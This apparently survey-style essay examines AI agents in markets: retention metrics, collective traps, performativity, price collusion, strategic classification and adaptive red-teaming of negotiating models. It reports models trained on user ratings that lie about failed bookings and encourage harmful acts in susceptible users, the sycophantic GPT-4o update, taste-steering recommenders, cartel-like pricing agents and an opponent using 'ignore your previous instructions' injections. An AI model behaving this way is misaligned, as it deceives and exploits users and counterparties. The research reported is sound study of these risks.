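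These users had no habits and paid nothing to switch. When Qwen3 came late, they had presumably already learned to prefer Kimi K2.5, the second-best system, and had little reason to try Qwen3. Kimi received 29.4% of the questions in that run, compared with 15.8% when Qwen3 was available from the start. Users got worse answers as a result. Weighted by each system's share of questions, the average benchmark score was about 42 when Qwen3 came late and 48 when it was there from the start. Someone who always used Qwen3 would have got 60.

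Kim and colleagues treat a share above the expected one as a sign of dominance, but well-informed users would all choose the best system, so even 57.8% is too low. DeepSeek did as well by entering late as by starting early, so the simulation doesn't show a general penalty for latecomers. The percentages also appear to come from single runs of 500 choices. With only ten users, a few lucky answers early on could have changed them a lot.

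### When everyone else is using it

A student may stay on Instagram because all her friends are there. Her return shows that she prefers using it to being the only one without it, but she might be happier if it didn't exist.

Suppose that, compared with the platform not existing, a user is $10 a month worse off if everyone including her uses it, and $60 worse off if everyone except her does. She would then want $50 a month to leave on her own, but would pay $10 a month to have the platform disappear. The usual measure of consumer surplus takes other people's use as given, so it would record a benefit of $50 a month.

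*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether TikTok and Instagram make college students better off, using experiments that gave students a financial incentive to answer truthfully. On the usual measure, both platforms did. Once the estimate included the harm to people who stay off a platform while others use it, both made students worse off. The 2023 version of the paper reports that large shares of each platform's active users would prefer that it did not exist. The result may not hold for older people, whose social lives probably depend less on these platforms.

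AI-written cover letters could become a similar trap, because an applicant who gives them up while others keep using them is at a disadvantage, even if everyone would rather go back to writing their own.

### Harm that users don't notice

People won't leave a product over a harm they never discover. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Like a return visit, a thumbs-up depends on whether the user ends the interaction satisfied. They trained the models over several rounds, each using new ratings of the latest version.

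In one task, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the tool and tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions an error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. A real traveller would discover at the airport that they had no booking, and might never use the assistant again.

Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Users discover the lies through experience, but a woman who stays at home on this advice probably never learns that the tool failed, so she has no reason to stop using it.

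In another task, a chatbot acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but 2% preferred encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and encouraged only them. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear).

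Retention would not reveal this any better. The 2% will probably stay, since they are the ones who liked the encouragement. Even if they all left, retention would fall by at most two percentage points.

Williams and colleagues simulated the susceptible users by prompting a model to give ratings in this way. Their experiments show that a model can learn to identify such people if they exist, but not how many there are. They mainly trained a small Llama 3 model, though Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after training.

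### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May, explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

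Before release, the results of automated evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compared them with users who still had the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impression against the good results. It chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision.

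Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which relays New York Times reporting. It reports that a version known internally as HH won the A/B tests because people returned more often. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a blog post by varunprajan, quotes a Times passage that attributes this to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH seemed off.

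This is probably the clearest real case in which people returned more often to a worse product, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The press accounts don't give the size of the increase. OpenAI had also been working on memory and fresher information, so some people may have come back for those improvements and put up with the flattery. Others may have wanted the warmth. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later brought back a warmer tone because users of GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, missed the older model's friendliness.

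If the model praises a man's plan to quit his job and he returns the next morning to discuss it further, OpenAI can't tell from his return whether quitting was wise. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret the flattery, but not when they fail to connect it with the decision that went wrong.

### Telling satisfied users from captured ones

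Unlike a captured user, a satisfied user would still come back if leaving were easy, if she had taken a break, and if she knew what the product had done for her. A firm can change each of these conditions for a random group of its users and compare their return rate with everyone else's.

An assistant's maker could test whether people return because switching is difficult by offering to transfer their notes to a rival for free. If 80% of users normally return, a rate of 78% among those with the offer would mean that the difficulty of switching kept few people from leaving, while a rate of 50% would mean it kept many. The offer also reminds people that rivals exist, so the comparison group should get the same reminder without the transfer.

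The payments in Allcott and colleagues' experiment worked as a forced break. Only about a third of the reduction in use lasted into the next three weeks. A lasting reduction is hard to interpret by itself, because people also fail to resume things that are good for them, such as going to the gym. It would help to ask people during the break how much they want to use the product next month, and to let them set a binding limit on that use. Even then, long use may have changed what they want, and a few weeks away may not undo that.

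Researchers can't detect a collective trap by having one person take a break. A student who leaves Instagram while her friends stay may miss it badly and hurry back, as we would expect if she and her friends were in such a trap. Researchers would have to get her whole circle of friends to stop together, and then ask whether they want to start again.

An easy exit or a break from the product doesn't give users a reason to leave if they haven't noticed the harm, so testing for unnoticed harm requires giving them fuller information. The booking assistant's maker could show a random group of users a log of every failed booking. A sharp fall in their return rate would mean that earlier returns had overstated the assistant's value. This only works for failures that the firm can detect and is willing to admit. The firm would also have to examine the most susceptible users separately, because an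 average over all users could easily hide harm to 2% of them.

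## Agents that change the market they learn from

A music service that recommends a lot of jazz may find a year later that its listeners like jazz more. Its data will then support recommending even more jazz, although the data partly reflect its own earlier recommendations. *Performativity* is the effect that a deployed agent or model has on the data later used to judge or train it. Agents also affect one another's data, because the price one seller charges is part of the market that other sellers learn from.

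### Stable and optimal choices

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2020, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, set out the resulting theory. An agent's settings, θ, determine the distribution *D*(θ) from which its data *z* will come. Its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

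PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Changing θ therefore changes both how well the agent does on given data and the data themselves. A choice of θ is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best choice for the data it produces, so an agent that retrains on those data will choose it again.

Suppose an agent chooses a level of promotion, θ, for a product and earns θ*z* − θ²/2, where *z* is customers' average taste for the product. Its loss is the negative of this payoff. Promotion also raises taste, so *z* = 10 + 0.25θ.

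An agent that takes taste as given does best by setting θ equal to *z*. It first sees a taste of 10 and chooses θ = 10, which raises taste to 12.5. It then chooses θ = 12.5, which raises taste to 13.1, and so on until both settle at the stable point of about 13.3, where the payoff is 88.9.

An agent that foresees its influence maximises θ(10 + 0.25θ) − θ²/2 instead. It chooses θ = 20, which moves taste to 15 and raises the payoff to 100. This choice is optimal but not stable, because an agent that inherited it and took the taste of 15 as given would cut promotion to 15, expecting to earn 112.5. Taste would then fall to 13.75, and the agent would earn only 93.75.

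Repeated retraining provably converges to a stable point when ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the data move when θ changes by one unit, β is how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, and γ is how sharply the loss curves as θ changes. In the example, β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.25, so each round of retraining closes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable point. If ε were above 1, each increase in promotion would lead to a larger one, and retraining would never converge.

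Miller and colleagues prove, using the same kind of payoff, that the stable point an agent converges to can be the worst choice available. Suppose nobody wants the product until someone promotes it, so that *z* = 0.6θ. The payoff is then 0.1θ², and any promotion is better than none. But an agent that starts without promotion sees no demand and never promotes. An agent that starts at θ = 20 sees a taste of 12, cuts back to 12, and keeps cutting toward zero. Zero is the worst outcome for the agent, though perhaps not for customers, who didn't want the product to begin with.

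An agent can change the market it learns from and still predict it accurately. If a shop's agent predicts that a new tea won't sell and puts it on the last page, that placement can make the prediction come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's forecasts can match the outcomes they cause, across every group one might check, while its performative risk (its average loss on the outcomes it influences) is as high as possible.

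### A higher payoff from changed tastes

The agent that foresees its influence earns 100 instead of 88.9, but this is no evidence that people are better off. Suppose θ is also the number of units sold, *z* is the price per unit, and θ²/2 is the cost of making and promoting the units. Suppose too that each unit is worth 10 to its buyer, and that promotion only makes her believe it is worth more.

| Units sold | Price | Agent's payoff | Total surplus |
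|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 75 | 50 |
| 13.3 | 13.3 | 88.9 | 44.4 |
| 20 | 15 | 100 | 0 |

In the last row, buyers pay 15 for something worth 10 to them. They lose 5 on each of 20 units, or 100 in all, and the agent gains that 100.

Promotion can also help people discover something they enjoy. If a customer learns to love olives, a jar may really be worth 15 to her after the promotion. Total surplus then equals the agent's payoff in every row, and θ = 20 gives the highest total surplus. The sales figures are the same whether or not the promotion raises what the jar is really worth to her.

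Surveys don't fully solve this. If we ask the customer after her taste has changed, she may sincerely say that the olives are worth 15, but the agent helped to produce that answer. If we use her earlier answer, we ignore anything she has learned since. We could ask people in advance which influences on their tastes they would welcome, or compare them later with similar people whom the agent never reached. The comparison would show how much the agent had changed their tastes, but someone would still have to judge whether the change was good for them.

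### When agents learn to steer

An agent can use its influence without understanding it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender can improve its results by finding what its users like, as its designers intended, or by changing its users until they like what it recommends. Krueger and colleagues call the second incentive hidden as long as the training process doesn't lead the system to act on it. They warn that a change to the training process can reveal it, and suggest that designers manage such incentives directly so that they don't have to foresee every form of manipulation.

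The length of time over which the agent earns its reward is one such feature of training. Suppose an agent at the stable point tries θ = 20 for a week, which is too short a time for tastes to change. It earns 20 × 13.3 − 200, or about 67, which is less than the 88.9 it earned before, so it returns to its old setting. If the trial lasts until tastes have adjusted, the agent earns 100 and keeps the new setting. This complicates the case for rewarding long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weigh more heavily after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A longer horizon penalises flattery that users come to regret, but it also rewards an agent for changing what will satisfy them.

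Market selection can have the same effect without any training. If each shop has its own regular customers and is the only one shaping their tastes, a shop that happens to choose θ = 20 will earn more than the others, and they will copy it. But when hundreds of shops share the same customers, a single shop that promotes more pays the full cost and barely changes anyone's taste, so it earns about 67 and the others don't copy it.

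### How far one firm can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure a firm's influence by the largest average change it could cause in a population:

*P* = sup over *f* of the average over people *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))].

Here *z*(*u*) is a person's data now, *z*_f(*u*) is what that data would be if the firm took action *f*, and "dist" is any distance measure that suits the question, such as minutes of viewing. "Sup" means that we use the action with the largest effect. If the agent in the example is at the stable point and can choose any θ from 0 to 20, its power over taste is about 3.3, because it could lower taste from 13.3 to 10 by stopping promotion.

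Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little power gains little from steering. If the firm only learns from existing data, its loss is at most 4*LP* above the best achievable loss, where *L* is how sensitive the loss is to the data and *P* is the firm's power. The bound is useful mainly when *P* is close to zero. In the example, it allows a gain of up to 267, but the actual gain from steering is 11.

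They also show how competition changes the outcome. Suppose *C* firms each shape the tastes of an equal share of the population, and each chooses its best promotion given what the others do. In the example, each firm chooses θ = 10/(0.75 − 0.25/*C*). A monopolist chooses 20, each of two firms chooses 16, and each of ten firms chooses about 13.8. As the number of firms grows, their choices approach the stable point of 13.3. If the firms collude, they choose 20, as a monopolist would.

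Competition therefore removes the gain from deliberate steering, but it doesn't return taste to 10. With a thousand firms, each correctly thinks that its own promotion barely changes taste, but their combined promotion keeps it at 13.3.

Personalisation increases a firm's power to change people's behaviour. In a version of the model where people change their behaviour to qualify for something the firm offers, a single rule mostly affects those who nearly qualify. A firm that can set a separate rule for each person can move everyone as far as they are willing to go, which is the greatest power possible in that model. An AI agent that talks to each customer individually comes closer to this than a shop window that shows everyone the same display. People's alternatives still limit the firm's power, because nobody will go to more trouble than the service's added value over their next best option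 justifies.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this kind of power for search engines. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and made about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. Where the page also showed adverts or shopping boxes, the combined loss was 66%. The effect seemed larger on Bing, though the volunteers made few searches there.

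The experiment imitated conduct for which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017. Google had moved rival price-comparison services down the page and displayed its own prominently. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

If a page gets 40 clicks per hundred searches in first place, the average effect implies about 23 in second place. A model that learns from raw clicks will treat this difference as evidence about the page unless its developers use one of the many methods of correcting for position. The experiment shows that ranking changes what people click today, which is enough to distort the attention signal. It is much weaker evidence of a change in taste, because it did not test whether people come to want different things after months of a particular ranking.

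### Prices that other agents help to set

Two firms can also earn more by keeping prices high together. Suppose two shops each buy watch cases for $6 and sell 50 a week at $8, for a weekly profit of $100. If both raise the price to $12 and total sales fall from 100 to 80, each shop's profit rises to $240. The 80 buyers pay $4 more for the same case, and the other 20 go without. If those 20 valued a case at $10 on average, customers lose $360 a week while the shops gain $280, so total surplus falls by $80.

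Either shop could earn even more by cheating. If it cut its price to $11 and sold 70 cases as a result, it would earn $350. Economists therefore define a cartel by whether its members punish price cuts severely enough to make them unprofitable. High prices alone don't show that anyone would punish a price cut.

Fish and colleagues reported that pricing agents built on language models kept prices above the competitive level. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) notes that their evidence that agents punished rivals for cutting prices came partly from a correlation between each firm's price and its rival's previous price, and partly from what the agents wrote about their plans. But prices also move together when each firm does what is most profitable today. Tran and Yu repeated the correlation test with a model, gpt-oss-20b, for which only the current period counted. The same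 correlation appeared, even though the model had no reason to punish anyone.

Tran and Yu's own method is a *paired deviation test*. They copy a running simulated market, including the agents' notes and all future random draws. In the copy, they force one firm to cut its price by 10% for one period, then compare the rival's behaviour in the two versions. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the forced cut is to 1.63. If the rival also drops to 1.63 in the next period, it has matched the full cut and its response is 1. The response of a rival interested only in current profit would be about 0.3 to 0.4. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment if it exceeds that level and the cut doesn't pay for the firm that made it.

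They used the test to find out what small language models learn from *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions more likely when they earn more. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B set prices so high that it earned 13% of the competitive profit. They then trained it against one of three rivals: a copy of itself, a "tit-for-tat" program that repeated the model's last price, or a "cheater" that undercut the monopoly price in about half the periods. The table shows the results when they then paired each trained model with its own copy. On both indices, 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a monopolist or cartel would achieve.

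| Rival in training | Price index | Profit index | Response to a 10% cut | Effect of a cut on the cutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 | No clear gain or loss |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0 | Gains |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1 | Loses |

The pairs in the last two rows both charge about twice their cost and earn about 50% more than competitive firms would. The model trained against tit-for-tat learned not to cut prices, but it doesn't respond when its copy cuts them. The model trained against the cheater learned to copy its rival's last price, which happens to punish price cuts.

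Customers pay the same high prices whether or not the agents punish price cuts by matching them, and the higher profit doesn't come from any improvement in what they buy. The right remedy probably differs, though. If no agent punishes cuts, a new competitor or a retrained agent could profitably undercut the others, and the high prices might not last. If the agents match cuts, someone may have to change how they respond to one another.

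The punishment was also fragile. It appeared in only four of nine training runs against the cheater, and in the main pairs a price cut of up to 5% was profitable even when the rival matched it. A full price war would have deterred the cheater and earned the model more, but the model almost never tried one during training, so it never learned to use one. When Tran and Yu forced some price wars during training, the model did learn to use them, but mostly in situations similar to the forced ones.

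Older, simpler learning programs, which keep a table of how much profit each action has made, did learn to punish cheating in the pricing game. In a simulated financial market, the same kind of program held back its trading almost as much as a cartel would, but its rivals never responded to cheating, and cheating was profitable. The programs held back because bad luck early on had made some aggressive trades look unprofitable, and they had stopped trying them.

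Tran and Yu prompted nine larger or newer setups to set prices without further training. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. When Tran and Yu restated all amounts in a currency unit ten times smaller, most of the open models changed their prices relative to the competitive level, which suggests that they were anchoring on round or familiar numbers. Several also wrote about price wars but never started them.

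Tran and Yu warn against concluding that language models can't collude. They trained models of at most 4 billion parameters in markets with two firms, and did not test other companies' leading models. Their test also requires a market that someone can copy, so auditors of a deployed agent would need to replicate its market or compare similar markets.

### The payment rule as a reward

Prices depend on the rules of the market as well as on the firms in it. An agent that learns by trading is rewarded for whatever the market pays for, so whoever writes the market's rules also designs the agent's reward. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, give the example of stock exchanges that process orders continuously. A trader who reacts a millisecond sooner can profit at the expense of slower ones, so firms compete on speed. The assistants that took the first offer in Magentic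 Marketplace similarly rewarded sellers for responding quickly.

*The Market Is the Reward* is a position paper, which argues that researchers should design markets together with the agents that trade in them. It states this as a problem with two levels. A designer chooses rules *d*, the people and agents respond with behaviour π\*(*d*), and the designer looks for the rules that

maximise *J*(*d*, π\*(*d*)), subject to *U*_h(*d*, π\*(*d*)) being at least a set minimum for every person *h*.

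*J* is an objective for the whole market, such as accurate prices, and *U*_h is how well each person does. The minimum for each person might be what they get under the existing rules. Most research on trading agents keeps the rules, *d*, fixed and improves one agent's behaviour. Chen and colleagues think this credits the agent with profits that come partly from the rules.

A simulated betting market illustrates the argument. Traders bet on up to 60 contracts, each on whether a dataset will come out within twelve days. A monitor searches for evidence, which informs both the traders and the reviewer who decides how each contract pays out. The signal is the number of reports, and the value is the new information they contain.

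When the monitor earned money only for new evidence, the market settled an average of 0.80 contracts wrongly per simulated world. When the monitor earned money for every report, it also posted repeats of old ones, which used up the reviewer's effort. Wrong settlements rose to an average of 2.22 per world, increasing in 34 of the 40 worlds.

Chen and colleagues concede that they largely built this result into the simulation, so it illustrates how a bad payment rule can do harm but is weak evidence of how often that happens. The market's overall score, *J*, adds up the improvement in price accuracy and subtracts 0.5 for each wrong settlement. Avoiding 1.42 wrong settlements should therefore have raised *J* by about 0.7, but it rose by only 0.09, from 2.62 to 2.71, which implies that the accuracy part of the score got worse.

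The payment rule also affected how much a better agent appeared to be worth. In six of the worlds, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read the news for their principals. When the monitor was paid for new evidence, Sonnet's principals earned 12.5 more per episode than Haiku's. When it was paid per report, the gap was 2.9, give or take 3.9. The repeats hardly affected the accuracy of either model's forecasts, and Chen and colleagues don't know why the gap shrank.

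In an Anthropic experiment, Claude models traded real goods on people's behalf. The same bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and for $65 when the stronger Opus did. Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at about 4 on a scale of 1 to 7. A firm that compared the two agents by revenue would prefer Opus, although the bicycle was no better and the buyer paid $27 more.

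Chen and colleagues recorded several predictions in advance, including that tuning the monitor and the reviewer together would help more when evidence mattered more for settlement. Instead, the benefit fell from 3.0 to −0.3 as they raised the importance of evidence from none to its highest level. Their explanation is that a reviewer prepared for the worst case still benefits from whatever evidence arrives.

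Designing all parts of the market together raised *J* from 2.62 to 4.69, but nearly all of the gain came from *batch clearing*, a rule that collects orders and executes them together at a single price. This removes the advantage of acting first. With the simpler simulated traders, it turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a profit of 9.2. When Claude models read the news, batch clearing still raised *J*, but the slow traders were about 0.8 worse off than under continuous trading.

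## Counterparties that adapt: how their feedback differs from a fixed metric

Suppose a shopping agent buys second-hand bicycles for its users and accepts any offer at least 20% below the asking price. Sellers usually list these bicycles at $100. Each is worth $90 to a buyer, who pays $80 and gains $10. The agent's developer tests the rule on a thousand recorded listings, and it does well. Then sellers work out the rule. They list the same bicycles at $125 and sell them for $100, so each buyer pays $10 more than the bicycle is worth to them.

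The test on recorded listings is a *static metric*, a scoring rule that doesn't change in response to the agent being scored. We can write it as *S*(θ), where θ is everything about the agent that its developer can set. In the real market, the score is *S*(θ, φ), where φ is what the sellers do. If the sellers choose whatever earns them the most against this agent, φ\*(θ), the agent's score is *S*(θ, φ\*(θ)). The test instead keeps φ at the value it had when the listings were recorded. *Adversarial feedback* is feedback from parties who adapt to the agent and gain from influencing what it does or learns. It causes what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart.

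One difference from a fixed metric is that when a developer repairs one weakness, counterparties look for another to exploit. Suppose the developer makes the agent ignore listings above $110. Sellers then list at $110, sell for $88, and leave out the lights and lock, which were worth $15 to the buyer. She pays $88 for something worth $75 to her.

Past data also mislead, because sellers would have responded differently to a different rule. Suppose the developer has records only from the months when sellers listed at $125, and none of them went below $100. Judging by those records, an agent that paid at most $85 would buy nothing. But a seller who would settle for $70 will take $85 if the agent won't pay more, and the buyer gains $5. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) allows for this with *Stackelberg regret*, which compares a learner's losses with those of the best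 fixed rule in hindsight, counting how people would have responded to that rule. Performativity can also make old data misleading, but it doesn't require anyone who gains from misleading the agent.

People can even choose their feedback to steer the algorithm that learns from it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes ride-sharing drivers who log off together. The pricing algorithm raises fares in response to the apparent shortage, and the drivers log back on to earn the higher fares.

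Unlike a benchmark, a counterparty can resist a bad deal, bargain or leave, which can work in users' favour. If buyers notice they are overpaying for bicycles, they will stop buying them, and inflated asking prices will stop being profitable.

### Rules for people who will respond to them

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled this problem as a game. A "Jury" publishes a rule *f* that accepts people (+1) or rejects them (−1). A "Contestant" with features *x* can then change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). He moves to

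Δ(*x*) = the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection to the person being judged, so he changes his features only if he can get accepted for less than 2. The Jury wants its decision to be right for the person as he was before the change.

Their example is a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. Suppose it wants pupils from homes with more than 100 books, a used book costs $5, and a place is worth $400 to every family. If the school requires 100 books, any family with more than 20 will buy the rest. If it requires 180, only families that started with more than 100 will. The 180-book requirement picks the right pupils, but a family with 101 books has to spend $395 on books it doesn't want. The requirement stops working if rich families will pay more for a place than poor ones, because the number of books then partly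 measures wealth.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding nearly the best rule when costs have a simple form, as they do with books. For general costs, they prove that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of the theory of stable and optimal choices discussed earlier.

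Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change the length of a message but would lose revenue by removing a link. When they simulated spammers who adapted in this way, their method did better than a standard classifier, even with little gaming and a wrong estimate of the spammers' costs. But they did not observe real spammers responding to the new rule, and they admit that they chose the cost figures rather arbitrarily.

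The Jury could also keep its rule secret, as the data firm Artemis does with its filter for wash trades. Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is fragile because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from who gets accepted. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that a Jury with a secret rule no longer knows what people are responding to. If the school secretly requires 180 books and families guess 100, they will stop buying at 100 and the school will reject most of the pupils it wanted.

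### Who moves first

In Hardt and colleagues' game, the Jury moves first. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order depends on how quickly each side adapts, and that the slower side in effect moves first. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write messages that get past the current version. If its owner retrains it every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers have to anticipate how the filter will react.

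Both sides can be better off when the people being judged move first. Suppose a marketplace predicts sellers' quality from how polished their photos are, and sellers can inflate this measure by up to 3 units. In Zrnic and colleagues' linear model, if sellers inflate it by *m*, the marketplace's best weight for the measure is 1/(1 + *m*²), compared with 1 without inflation. Inflation then raises a seller's predicted quality by *m*/(1 + *m*²).

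| Who moves first | Inflation | Weight | Rise in predicted quality | Error from inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Sellers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Sellers have no reason to limit inflation when the marketplace commits to a weight first, but when it retrains quickly, they know that more inflation will reduce the weight, so they stop at 1. They get better predictions and the marketplace makes smaller errors.

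Every seller in the linear model inflates by the same amount, so the marketplace could remove the problem by subtracting that amount, a remedy the model leaves out. But Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for a model of accept-or-reject decisions in which only the worse candidates inflate. In that model, neither side does worse when the candidates move first.

A more serious limitation is that the sellers in effect choose one level of inflation together. A single seller among thousands barely affects the weight, so it would inflate by the full 3 even if the marketplace retrained every hour. The drivers had to coordinate for the same reason. Their case also shows a danger of adapting quickly, because an algorithm that reacts to every dip in supply is easy to manipulate, and passengers pay the higher fares.

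### Gaming or improvement?

People who respond to a rule may improve instead of gaming it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule *f* produces as the average change in people's true quality *Y* when they respond to it:

*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after responding to *f*] − E[*Y*].

If *I*(*f*) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, they say that it encourages gaming.

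Miller, Milli and Hardt give the example of a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the policy will improve applicants' skills. If good programmers simply tend to contribute more, it will only produce more contributions. The company may see the same correlation in its past data either way. They prove that any method for designing rules that encourage improvement must also solve a causal inference problem.

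The company can't avoid this problem by using only measures that cause quality. In the marketplace that ranks sellers by how few goods customers return, a low return rate doesn't make a watch case better. The ranking will still improve the cases if making them sturdier is the cheapest way to reduce returns, but customers will be worse off if it is cheaper to make returns difficult. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule uses only a measure that has no effect on quality, and people still improve because it is easier to raise quality and the measure together.

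The marketplace therefore needs to know what sellers will do and how this will affect customers. It can't learn this from the old correlation between returns and quality. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes earlier methods that experiment while a rule is in use or infer causes from differences between published rules. These methods need further assumptions and apply to predicting quantities, not to accept-or-reject decisions.

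Miller and colleagues also point out that people usually take the system operator's point of view when they call something gaming. The ride-sharing company may see the drivers' coordinated absence as manipulation, while the drivers may see it as bargaining over pay.

### An opponent rewarded only for profit

Developers often test agents against a fixed list of known attacks. Deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses is called *red teaming*. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list with an opponent that learns. The opponent was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and a search program repeatedly rewrote its instructions, using only the opponent's profit as feedback. In each of five rounds, the program wrote three variants of every surviving set of instructions, had them play against the target, and kept the four that earned the most.

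Wang and colleagues used four games and six target models. In ultimatum bargaining, two players divide 100 and each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves them 40 to share. If they can't agree, both get zero. In the trading game, the opponent buys something that costs the target 40 to supply and is worth 80 to the opponent. In the public project, each player gains 70 if their contributions reach 100, and otherwise they get their money back. In the auction, two bidders submit sealed bids for an item worth 30 to each of them.

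The table shows the opponent's average profit against two of the targets, before and after the search.

| Game | GPT-OSS-120B, before | After | GPT-5.2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | 20.5 | 65.0 | 20.25 | 39.1 |
| Trade | 29.1 | 60.3 | 17.9 | 36.8 |
| Public project | 14.5 | 70.0 | 16.5 | 31.3 |
| Auction | 12.2 | 29.2 | 7.6 | 16.8 |

In ultimatum bargaining against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the opponent ended up taking 95 of the 100. GPT-OSS-120B got 5 and had costs of 30, so it lost 25, although it could have refused and lost nothing. In the public project, the same model paid the full 100 for something worth 70 to it.

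Before the search, the opponent earned almost exactly the same from both targets in ultimatum bargaining. A developer who tested the targets only against this pre-search opponent would have thought they bargained equally well.

The opponent's profit also doesn't fully measure the harm to the target. In ultimatum bargaining, GPT-5.2 lost an average of 13.1 while its opponent earned less than 40. Kimi-K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, lost only 2.4 on average, although its opponent earned more, 42.4. Kimi-K2 made a deal every time, but GPT-5.2 didn't. Every deal creates a total profit of 40, and GPT-5.2 and its opponent had a combined average profit of only 26, so about 13 of their 20 talks must have ended in a deal. GPT-5.2 lost about 20 in each of those and nothing in the rest. A target can protect itself by walking away, but GPT-5.2 didn't do this often enough.

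The printed 95% intervals for the increase in the opponent's profit are all mistakenly centred on its final profit. For GPT-OSS-120B, for example, Wang and colleagues report an increase of 44.5 with an interval from 65 to 65. If we read the 24 intervals as estimates of the final profit, they all lie entirely above the starting profit, so the main finding still holds.

The opponent invented urgency, claimed false limits on what it could pay, and posed as an official with authority over the game. Wang and colleagues say it relied mainly on such negotiation tactics rather than prompt injection. But in several of their published examples, the opponent tells the target to ignore its previous instructions, which most people would call prompt injection. Testing the target against a conventional list of attacks might therefore have revealed some of these weaknesses.

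### Did the repairs work?

Wang and colleagues then showed each target its worst games and had it write a short list of lessons, which they added to its instructions. In ultimatum bargaining, GPT-OSS-120B went from losing 25 to gaining 7, and GPT-5.2 from losing 13.1 to gaining 9.3. All six targets ended with a gain, but none came close to the gain of roughly 20 that an even split would have given them.

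These gains were measured against the same opponent that had found the weaknesses. This shows that the targets learned to resist tactics they had already met, but an opponent that can adapt again may find new ones. The paper mentions preliminary evidence, without figures, that most repaired targets also held up against a newly trained opponent, while a minority needed more rounds of repair.

It would also help to know how repaired targets treat honest partners, because a target that refuses every offer in ultimatum bargaining never loses money but is useless to its principal.

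### When the other side can remember and refuse

The targets started every conversation afresh and had no one else to deal with. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents that could remember who had cheated them and trade with someone else. Each agent could produce one of three goods, losing 1 for every unit it made and gaining 3 for every unit of the other two goods it consumed. The agents had to barter. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return.

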